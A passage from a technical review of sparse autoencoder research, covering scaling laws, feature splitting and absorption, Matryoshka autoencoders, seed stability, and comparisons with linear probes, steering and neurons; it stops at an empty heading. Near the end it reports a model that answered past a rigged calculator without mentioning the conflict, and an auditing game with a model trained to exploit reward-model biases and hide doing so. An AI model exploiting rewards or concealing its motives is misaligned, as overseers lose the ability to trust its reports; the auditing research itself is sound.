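Michaud and colleagues leave the question open, because nobody knows α or β for a real model. To estimate α, they ranked the latents of some Gemma Scope autoencoders by how often they fired. The frequencies fell with rank as power laws with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, so they inferred an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their own model the exponent is 1 + α, which would make α negative and favour the harmless case. Latents may also fire at different rates from the features they represent, so this is weak evidence either way.

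To estimate β, they trained autoencoders on artificial manifolds. On the surfaces of spheres with 6 to 8 dimensions, β was only about 0.05, and on the higher-dimensional spheres the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis.

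A likely reason is that a latent with a fixed threshold can't respond to direction alone when points vary in length. For example, a point of length 2 that is 60 degrees from the latent's direction gets the same score as a point of length 1 exactly along it. The tests used ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, so TopK latents, which have no fixed threshold, might behave differently.

Varying lengths are probably more realistic. Olah argues in Anthropic's update that if a feature can be present more or less strongly, every point on its manifold should extend into a ray from the origin. Michaud and colleagues think the strongest argument that manifolds do not ruin scaling is their result with varying lengths.

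The researchers also looked for crowded latents directly. If many latents covered one low-dimensional manifold, neighbouring decoder columns would be almost parallel. In Gemma Scope autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, few columns were nearly parallel. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one they examined, those neighbours were all dead. An autoencoder for the image model Inception-v1 had more near-parallel columns, which may be duplicates. The Gemma Scope results are decent evidence against severe crowding in those dictionaries, but weaker evidence against crowding on manifolds with many dimensions, where even thousands of latents need not lie so close together.

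### Does one law hold for every layer?

Gao's joint law comes from one layer of GPT-4. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted a separate law at each of the 68 layers across Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders. With 50 active latents, the benefit of adding latents was high at the first layers, fell in the middle layers and rose again about five sixths of the way through the model.

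They compared this pattern with the shape of the activations, using intrinsic dimension (the number of independent ways in which nearby activations vary) and curvature (how far they depart from a flat surface). In the 9B model, one measure of curvature explained 93% of the variation in the width exponent between layers. Together with intrinsic dimension, it also predicted held-out blocks of layers better than any formula based on depth alone.

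Curvature and intrinsic dimension tend to rise together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial manifolds in which the two varied independently. For manifolds with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell with width, while curvature explained 9%. Curvature better predicted the error left at the largest width, explaining 51% of the variation compared with 23% for intrinsic dimension. Flat manifolds had almost no error left, which makes sense because a few active latents can combine only into a flat surface, which fits a curved one imperfectly.

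The artificial results are cleaner than those for Gemma. Most Gemma layers have dictionaries of only two widths, and two points aren't enough to tell whether the error follows a power law or has a floor. Zaher and colleagues therefore fitted most layers without a floor, which lowers the estimated exponent. At five sixths of the depth, their exponents came within about 0.03 of the 0.181 in Gao's law for GPT-4, but the two aren't directly comparable because Gao's law includes a floor. Fitting Gao's curve without one, between widths of 16,384 and 65,536, would give about 0.10. The wider Gemma Scope dictionaries also trained on more data, so width was not the only difference.

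The study still gives a good reason not to apply one layer's exponent to another. It does not settle the question about manifolds, because it measures how the error changes, not how many features the latents find.

### Lower error and better latents

People use autoencoders for their latents and seldom for their reconstructions, so Gao and colleagues checked whether wider dictionaries improved anything besides reconstruction. In GPT-2 small, more latents generally improved the match between single latents and 61 known concepts. The effects of removing a latent also became concentrated on fewer output tokens. These trends support training wider dictionaries, but there is no fitted law for them to predict how wide a dictionary must be to represent a given concept.

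Anthropic's researchers recommend still inspecting latents by hand, because loss predicts usefulness imperfectly and may stop predicting it at a large enough scale. Useful latents can also appear late in training. In the 16-million-latent GPT-4 autoencoder, latents that matched the known concepts began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens, a quarter of the way through the run.

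## Do wider dictionaries find the same features, or different ones?

Scaling laws do not show whether the extra latents in a wider dictionary represent new concepts or divide the old ones differently. If they mostly divide the old ones differently, a latent that researchers have studied in one dictionary may have no counterpart in a wider one.

### One latent becomes several

A narrow dictionary trained on Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model had a single latent for base64 text. A wider one had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. This replacement of one broad latent with several more specific ones is called feature splitting.

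Splitting is often harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 16,000 latents had one for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Anyone who wants to detect the letter can use both. To count such splits, they trained a classifier on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on, counting a split each time an extra latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. Splits were more common in sparser autoencoders.

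### A general latent with holes

The same study found a less obvious problem in an autoencoder with 59 active latents per token at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. One latent detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A second latent, which responded to "short" and its variants, fired instead.

The "short" latent's column had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount in that direction. When Chanin and colleagues prompted the model for the first letter of "short", removing this latent had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they took the "starts with S" component out of its column, removing the latent had no significant effect.

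In feature absorption, a specific latent's direction comes to include part of a general latent's direction, and the general latent stops firing wherever the specific one fires.

The sparsity objective rewards this. Let s and w be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "starts with S" and "short", each with strength 1 when present. The activation is s + w on "short" and s on other words starting with S. Two dictionaries reconstruct both cases exactly:

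| Dictionary | Columns | Latents active on "short" | L1 norm on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | s and w | 2 | 2 |
| Absorbing | s and (s + w)/√2 | 1 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries use s alone on other S words. Both also have zero reconstruction error, so any penalty on the number of active latents or on the L1 norm favours absorption. TopK has no such penalty, but absorption frees one of its k places for another latent.

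An ordinary encoder can do this in one pass. The row s − w gives 1 on other S words and 0 on "short", and the row √2·w gives 0 on other S words and √2 on "short".

Absorption depends on "short" never occurring without "starts with S". In a toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues used four perpendicular features, one present on 25% of inputs and three on 5% each. When the features were independent, an autoencoder with four latents recovered them all. They then made the second feature occur only with the first. The first latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's column became a mixture of both features' directions. For this pair, this reduces the average number of active latents from 0.30 to 0.25.

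Reading the examples that activate such a latent would not reveal the holes.

### Measuring absorption

Spelling makes a convenient test because the right answer is never in doubt. For each letter, Chanin and colleagues did the following:

1. Train a linear probe on the subject model's activations to recognise words starting with the letter.
2. Find the main latent for the letter, along with any others it has split into.
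3. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are silent.
4. Estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's preference for the correct letter over the others.
5. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect is at least 1 larger than the next latent's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

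Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some that used an L1 penalty or TopK. The rate rose with width and with sparsity. Raising L0 improved the latents' recall but lowered their precision, as it had on artificial data.

The rate is probably an underestimate, because it ignores cases where several latents absorb the feature together or where the main latent still fires weakly. The measurement also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has copied the letter to the position where the model gives its answer. For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues replaced the causal step with a comparison of how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction. That version works at any layer, but it no longer tests whether the absorbing latent affects the answer.

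### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the objective so that absorption has a cost. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose a set of sizes M. For each size m in M, the first m latents must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest:

x̂ₘ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ

loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + α · L_aux

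The sum runs over the sizes in M, and L_aux is the auxiliary loss for dead latents. On Gemma-2-2B, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The encoder runs only once, so a latent has the same strength in every part that contains it.

Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the smallest part and the "short" latent is in a later one. The full dictionary has no error on the word "short", with or without absorption. The smallest part can use only the general latent. Its squared error is ‖w‖² = 1 if that latent fires and ‖s + w‖² = 2 if absorption stops it from firing, so absorption adds 1 to the loss each time the word appears.

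In a small model trained on children's stories, a dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names. In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents had separate ones for "Lily" and "Sue" but still had a general latent that fired on both.

At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 40 active latents per token, the results were:

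| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

Training with five nested parts took about 50% longer. As width grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, most Matryoshka scores held steady or improved, while those of other designs often got worse. The fall in absorption is better evidence than the gains on SCR and TPP, which were rejected in Chanin's audit. However, absorption was measured only on first-letter tasks.

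Nesting can also cause a problem, because the smallest part is a narrow dictionary that can reduce its error by tilting a general latent towards the specific features that often accompany it. *Feature Hedging* (2025) explores this by starting a tiny Matryoshka autoencoder at the correct solution, with one parent feature and three children, and examining how training moves it away under different weightings of the nested losses. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also does not guarantee the same general latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

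### The case against one true dictionary

Researchers once hoped that a wide enough dictionary would list a model's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say the units in such a list would need to be unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller units). They tested completeness and atomicity on GPT-2 small autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 latents and on two autoencoders from Gemma Scope.

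One way to test whether a narrower dictionary is complete is to add latents from a wider one. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, the narrower dictionary was missing that information; if the reconstruction gets worse, the information was already there and is now included twice. The latent's cosine similarity to its closest match in the narrower dictionary predicted the outcome fairly well. On GPT-2, latents with a similarity below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction.

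The wider dictionary had 1,536 latents, and 657 of them had no close match in the narrower dictionary of 768. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the narrower dictionary's squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the wider dictionary's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. The narrower dictionary was therefore missing information, as expected of a small dictionary.

Some latents in wider dictionaries resembled several latents in a narrower one, as if the wider dictionary had combined them. This casts doubt on whether latents are atomic. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time, but nine latents for combinations such as "blue square" need only one active. The sparsity objective therefore favours the nine, even if the model represents colour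 and shape independently.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the decoder columns of the first. This meta-autoencoder expressed each of the 49,152 columns as a sum of about four directions from a dictionary of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The capital-E direction looks like absorption. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

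The meta-autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the columns, leaving much of each latent unexplained. A shared direction could also mean either that the autoencoder fused separate features or that the subject model gives related concepts similar directions. All the GPT-2 dictionaries had an L0 between 35 and 44, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of width from those of too few active latents.

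Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the learned features depend on the random starting weights. They trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only those weights. Their strict definition of a shared latent, which Ghosh and colleagues later adopted, compares both encoder rows and decoder columns.

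By this definition, two autoencoders with 32,768 latents trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42% of them. Two with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in one still appeared in none of the other eight.

Latents that recurred across more seeds had better descriptions on average, but some that appeared with only one seed also scored well. One of these, with a detection score of 0.91, responded to words typical of disclaimers and court documents, while its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to punctuation and short connecting words. Each training run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run would find.

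Wider dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents, as did dictionaries with more active latents. Longer training increased the shared fraction. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty shared more than TopK dictionaries at similar sparsity. Earlier work with small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of latents were shared.

These figures may overstate how much the autoencoders disagree. Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence that latents that vary between seeds contribute little to reconstruction or to the subject model's predictions, and that they lie in small subspaces that recur across seeds. Two autoencoders could therefore find the same subspace but learn different directions within it.

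### The case for one

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that all this variation is compatible with a single true dictionary. Their postulate is that every activation is exactly

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M

where the M directions aᵢ are the atoms, the strengths zᵢ are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero. The atoms must also be distinct enough that two different combinations of up to K atoms never give the same activation. The three directions in the earlier hand-worked example break that rule if K is 2.

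Their first theorem is that no other dictionary of this kind can describe every activation exactly with fewer than K active latents. A dictionary with fewer than M latents needs at least 2K active latents for some activations. If there were a million atoms and K was 50, removing one latent from the dictionary would mean that some activations needed at least 100 active latents.

The theorem requires every combination of K atoms to occur at sufficiently varied strengths. This condition is hard to meet in language, where many features rarely or never appear together.

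Real dictionaries are much too small to hold every atom, and they reconstruct imperfectly. The second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. A dictionary of m latents recovers atom i, both its direction and when it fires, if the atom is present on a large enough share pᵢ of inputs:

pᵢ ≥ C · (p for all atoms outside the m most common, added up)

The constant C does not depend on m or M. As the dictionary widens, the sum on the right shrinks, so the dictionary recovers a growing list of atoms, starting with the most common. This holds under several conditions:

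- The dictionary allows K active latents, the same number as the true atoms.
- Training reaches an error within a constant factor of the lowest possible.
- Every input contains exactly K atoms, with well-spread strengths.
- Each atom appears without any given other atom at least a fixed share of the time.

The theorem's guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to i^(−2), the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows as √m, where m is the dictionary's width, so a dictionary four times as wide is guaranteed to recover only twice as many. If frequencies fall more slowly than 1/i, as Michaud and colleagues found for the latents of some Gemma Scope autoencoders, the theorem guarantees little until the dictionary holds nearly every atom. In simulations, autoencoders recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

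A third theorem drops the last condition for families with one parent atom and two children. Sufficiently wide dictionaries then have a latent that fires with the parent and one that fires with each child, which rules out absorption. This result differs from Chanin and colleagues' account partly because Peng and colleagues let a child be stronger than its parent, whereas both features in the "short" example always had strength 1. If "short" had strength 1.5, the activation s + 1.5w would not be a multiple of s + w, so a single absorbing latent would leave an error. The dictionary can avoid that error if it is allowed enough active latents.

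### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK autoencoders at nine widths, from 512 to 131,072, on about 90 million vectors from each of two models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. The number of active latents rose with width, from 32 to 128.

If wider dictionaries recover longer lists of the same atoms, latents from a narrow dictionary should reappear in all the wider ones. Peng and colleagues paired decoder columns one to one, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and called a latent persistent if it had a partner at every larger width. They also checked how much two seeds agreed:

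| Width | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Shared by two seeds, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

The figure of about 70% is for a width of 4,096. The share was lower at 32,768, even though latents there had to have matches at only two larger widths instead of five. Matching latents by when they fired gave 60% and 66% at a width of 4,096. Outside the narrowest dictionaries, common latents were clearly more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

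The second test compared dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on different collections of text, such as datasets with and without Wikipedia. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in the other dictionary. For principal components the median was 1% and the maximum 15%, so the overlap does not come only from similar data. However, some of the collections shared texts, which makes matches between their latents more likely.

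The third test used known hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. Averaged over categories, single latents detected both the broad and the narrow categories best at the two largest widths. Some broad latents disappeared and came back. For the latent that best detected words starting with "a", the share of words it caught was:

| Width | "ah…" | "ab…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
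| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of those words instead, and their columns contained part of the "a" direction. Peng and colleagues compare such mixtures to molecules that break up into atoms as the dictionary gets wider.

The return of the "a" latent is weaker evidence about width than it seems, because the number of active latents per text also differed, from 32 in the dictionary of 2,048 to 128 in the one of 131,072. When Peng and colleagues used 128 active latents at every width, the dip disappeared. The splitting may therefore have been caused by too few active latents rather than by an intermediate width, which fits the earlier evidence that many autoencoders are too sparse.

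### How far the two sides disagree

The two sets of results differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. At a width of 32,768, dictionaries trained with two different seeds shared 42% of their latents in Paulo and Belrose's experiment and 54.5% in Peng and colleagues'. The 54.5% figure comes from an easier test, which compares decoder columns but not encoder rows. The choice of pairing algorithm probably matters less than this difference, because in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, taking each latent's nearest neighbour gave almost the same matches as one-to-one pairing.

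As dictionaries get wider, the fraction of latents they share falls, but the number they share rises. In Peng and colleagues' seed test, the number went from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856 over the three widths. Paulo and Belrose conclude from the falling fraction that dictionaries diverge with scale. The recovery principle allows for a growing core of shared latents and an even faster-growing set of unstable ones. This pattern is also compatible with there being no true dictionary beyond the core.

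A threshold of 0.7 does not distinguish these possibilities, because mixtures can also pass it. The absorbing column (s + w)/√2 has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with w, so it would count as a match for a pure "short" latent. A real example is the "ab" latent at a width of 2,048, which Peng and colleagues break down as 0.85 parts "ab" to 0.36 parts "a". That is easily close enough to match the purer latent in the widest dictionary. Many persistent latents could be mixtures whose composition changes as the dictionary grows.

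The studies also used different kinds of models. Peng and colleagues studied text embeddings, which summarise whole passages for search and comparison, while Paulo and Belrose used MLP outputs at single tokens. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next. Until someone does, their results are decent evidence about embedding models but much weaker evidence about the activations that most sparse autoencoders are trained on.

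The choice of L0, the number of active latents, is the hardest difference to resolve. The recovery principle applies only when L0 is right, and nobody knows the right value for a real model, so any failure to find stable latents could be due to a wrong choice of L0. Using more active latents did not reliably help. It reduced agreement between seeds in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, and when Peng and colleagues raised L0 from 32 to 128 in the 4,096-wide Gemini dictionary, persistence fell from 72.6% to 58.7%.

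A decisive experiment would fix L0 in advance using an independent measure, such as the similarity between decoder columns that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose. It would train several seeds at each of many widths on a language model's residual stream, and require similarities near 0.95 for both encoder rows and decoder columns to count two latents as a match. If the theory is right, the number of latents that recur across seeds and widths should keep growing, general latents should lose their holes, and a meta-autoencoder trained on the widest dictionary should find little to break down. There is already one hint of this. Among latents for prefixes starting with "a", the median similarity between columns fell from 0.144 at a width of 32,768 to 0.008 at 131,072, although the number of active latents also doubled. If strict matches instead stopped accumulating, or latents that matched at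 one width kept recombining at the next, it would be better to follow Leask and colleagues' advice and choose a width for each task.

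## Is a large sparse autoencoder worth training when simpler methods exist?

Whether a large sparse autoencoder is worth training depends on whether the researcher already knows what to look for. To detect harmful requests, for example, a researcher can label examples and train a classifier on the subject model's activations, without training a sparse autoencoder. Sparse autoencoders have mostly performed worse than simpler methods on tasks of this kind. The evidence is mixed for more open-ended tasks, such as finding out why a model behaves oddly, where the researcher may have nothing to label.

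### Detecting a known concept

The simplest alternative is a linear probe, such as logistic regression on the raw activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions where an autoencoder should beat a probe. If each latent stands for one concept, a classifier that uses only a few latents should be less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data, which should help most when labels are few or wrong.

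The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a newspaper headline ran on the front page, and mainly used activations from the last token of each text at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. To build the autoencoder probes, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. Five baselines used the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

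With so many methods and tasks, some autoencoder probes will beat the baselines by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the baselines improves results. For each task, they chose the method with the best score on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, once with the autoencoder probes available and once without. Where the validation data would have been misleading, they compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression.

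| Condition | What they varied | Effect of autoencoder probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Nothing | Chosen on 14 of 113 tasks; average score slightly lower |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the labels flipped | No better than logistic regression |
| Shifted test data | Language, spelling or type of example, on 8 tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

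One latent shows how the last failure can happen. It detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the latent's AUC fell to 0.64 because it did not fire on the French phrase.

Dictionary width made little difference to these probes, while a higher L0 improved them. These results therefore give little reason to train a larger dictionary when the concepts are already known.

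Earlier work at Anthropic found a small advantage for autoencoder probes, but it used a single dataset and took each latent's highest value over the whole text instead of its value on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues also used the highest values, in tests on 60 tasks, autoencoder probes beat the last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. They then let the baselines learn which tokens to use, and the figure fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that this happened throughout the project, with promising results disappearing once the team found a strong baseline.

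At Google DeepMind, Smith and colleagues tested a single task that matters for safety, detecting whether a user intends harm. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's refusals) that were not in the training set. Some test prompts looked harmful but were not, such as a request to repeat a harmful text in capital letters. The results were:

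- A linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new datasets and jailbreaks.
- A single latent could not fit the training data.
- About 20 latents could fit it, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new data.
- Finetuning the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half of that gap.
- A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did clearly worse on the new data.

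The last result suggests that the autoencoder discards some of the relevant information, so choosing better latents would not fully solve the problem. Smith and colleagues do not know why. Harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts, which a probe can combine, or it may be a single concept that the autoencoder did not learn.

The team did not think this result alone was enough reason to change direction. But other groups had reported negative results on probing, steering and unlearning, and the few clear successes were on rather contrived tasks. The team therefore made fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority and turned to topics such as models trained to deceive. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), the team's leader describes a broader move towards work that researchers can check on objective tasks with today's models.

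A linear probe needs labelled examples for every new concept, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs training only once. This advantage did not help in either study, because the autoencoder probes also needed labels to choose their latents.

### Steering towards a known concept

To steer a model with latent i, researchers add its decoder column to the activation:

x_new = x + α · mᵢ · dᵢ

Here mᵢ is a typical scale for the latent, such as its maximum activation, and α sets the strength. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, has a language model rate the steered answers from 0 to 2 on three things: whether the concept appears (C), whether the answer follows the instruction (I) and whether it is fluent (F). The score is their harmonic mean,

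3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A latent that makes the model repeat "cake" endlessly therefore scores badly. AxBench is the negative result on steering that Smith and colleagues cite. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) likewise summarises earlier work as finding that latents are worse for steering than simple methods based on activations.

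Later work suggests that some of the problem is in the choice of latent. Arad and colleagues showed in 2025 that many latents hardly steer the model, and proposed choosing them by their effect on the output. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, suggest a different criterion. They measure

C_k = −(1/k) · Σ ln pⱼ

where the sum covers the k most likely next tokens. They then amplify a latent and keep those that change C_k most, in either direction. On three subject models, this improved steering scores by an average of 52.5% over the earlier criterion. The gain makes latents look better than AxBench did, but beating another way of choosing latents is not the same as beating simpler steering methods.

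The same study tested whether autoencoders with more interpretable latents are better for steering. Wang and colleagues trained 90 autoencoders, each with about 16,000 latents, covering five designs and six levels of L0 from about 50 to 820. They compared each autoencoder's automated interpretability score with its steering score on 100 latents and found a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.298. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable autoencoder in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

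The relationship was strongest in the sparsest dictionaries, with a correlation of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50. At an L0 of 160 or more, the correlation was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The relationship also disappeared overall when the researchers used only the latents their criterion had selected.

Noise may explain some of this. Each steering score is based on five held-out instructions per latent, and random error in either score pulls a rank correlation towards zero. Even so, the result fits the earlier finding that automated interpretability depends on when latents fire and hardly at all on their decoder directions, which steering uses.

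### Finding something nobody had listed

Autoencoders have been more helpful for noticing unexpected things in data. Smith and colleagues took their harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets, and the latents revealed formatting differences between them, such as prompts that ended in brackets. A probe could have used these differences to tell the classes apart without detecting harm. They removed the differences before comparing the methods, so the linear probes benefited from the autoencoder too.

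Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems in two datasets. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, one latent separated the classes with an AUC of 0.82 but fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts usually ended with a full stop, while the human ones were more likely to end with a space. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another latent often fired on sentences that were labelled grammatical but looked ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000.

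Logistic regression could have exposed both problems. When the researchers ran the first classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it was most active on punctuation, and the second classifier flagged many of the same bad labels. But the researchers already knew from the latents what to look for, so it is hard to judge how often a simpler method would have led to the discovery. A sparse autoencoder also has a practical advantage, because it splits a difference between two datasets into several latents with their own descriptions, while logistic regression gives a single direction that mixes them together.

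Developers have also used dictionaries to audit their models. During Anthropic's 2026 pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In one test, the correct answer to a sum was 491, but the researchers had rigged the calculator to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) traced the answer with an attribution graph built from latents. A latent for "ends in 91", active before the tool call, outweighed one for "ends in 92" on the tool's output. The latents helped confirm an explanation that another method had suggested. In an earlier Anthropic study of whether a Claude Sonnet model knew it was being tested, Nanda reports that simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

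An auditing game can measure how often a tool helps, which case studies cannot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of the biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent then investigated the model with different sets of tools, and succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned these were reward-model biases.

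Access to a sparse autoencoder did not reliably improve the agent's success rate. The agent found latents for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. In an earlier version of the game, agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on data that included the fictional documents, but failed with one trained without them.

This is a serious limitation for audits, because an auditor looking for a hidden motive may not know which text to add. The team that ran the test also developed a competing method, described below, and tested only one model. But the failure fits the earlier finding that rare concepts seldom get their own latents.

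### Are neurons readable after all?

There is less need to learn new units if the model's existing ones are readable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had been wrong to blame superposition for neurons that seemed to have several unrelated meanings.

The best-known neuron that seemed to mix unrelated meanings was in the image model InceptionV1 and responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both. He also retrained the model with newer architectural features but the same size and training data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none. On this account, much of what looks like arbitrary mixing is a neuron developing from one meaning into a related one. For example, one language-model neuron first detected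 "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Each neuron has two poles, its positive and negative activations. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that they depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as a single job. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to related people and MAGA hats.

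*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neurons to zero raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one dominant role, although some had several. Given a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish texts that activated the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. The comparison with random texts makes this test easy, as it does for latents.

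Other groups had compared neurons directly with learned dictionaries. Ye and colleagues ran SAEBench on the neurons of five language models. Some results for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B were:

| Units | Sparse probing | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.846 | 0.087 |
| Transcoder | 0.854 | 0.025 |
| All neurons | 0.827 | 0.000 |
| The 10 strongest neurons per token | 0.768 | 0.000 |
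| Neurons of a randomly initialised model | 0.798 | 0.007 |

The neurons did almost as well as the autoencoder on probing and showed no absorption. But the randomly initialised model came close to the neurons on both measures, so these results reflect the limits of the tests as much as the quality of the neurons. The sparse version used ten neurons per token, which is few enough to read, but they captured only 16% of the variance in the layer's output, compared with 70% for the autoencoder.

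Ye and colleagues also found that most transcoder latents had no close match among the neurons, and suggested that transcoders may invent features. A year later, Shabalin and Piotrowski concluded that many transcoder latents are copies of neurons. The findings are compatible because the copies are a minority of latents but are much more active than the others. In the late layers of Gemma 3 1B, they made up 5.9% of the transcoder's dictionary but 57.9% of all latent activity. In the late layers of the 27B model, they made up 37.1% of the dictionary and 82.8% of the activity.

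Their experiments also give one reason to train a wide dictionary, which is that it finds more repeatable latents that no single neuron matches. In a transcoder with 32,000 latents, about 9,800 reappeared when training started from another random seed, and 7,600 of these were copies of neurons, leaving 2,200 that were not. With a million latents, 22,000 reappeared and 10,500 were copies, leaving about 11,500. But these 11,500 latents accounted for only about 3% of the wider transcoder's activity, so they are more useful for finding rare concepts than for explaining most of what the layer does.

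Neurons were also about as readable as transcoder latents when Shabalin and Piotrowski looked only at the strongest activations. Over the full range of activations, the neurons were noticeably less readable.

### Replies to the case for neurons

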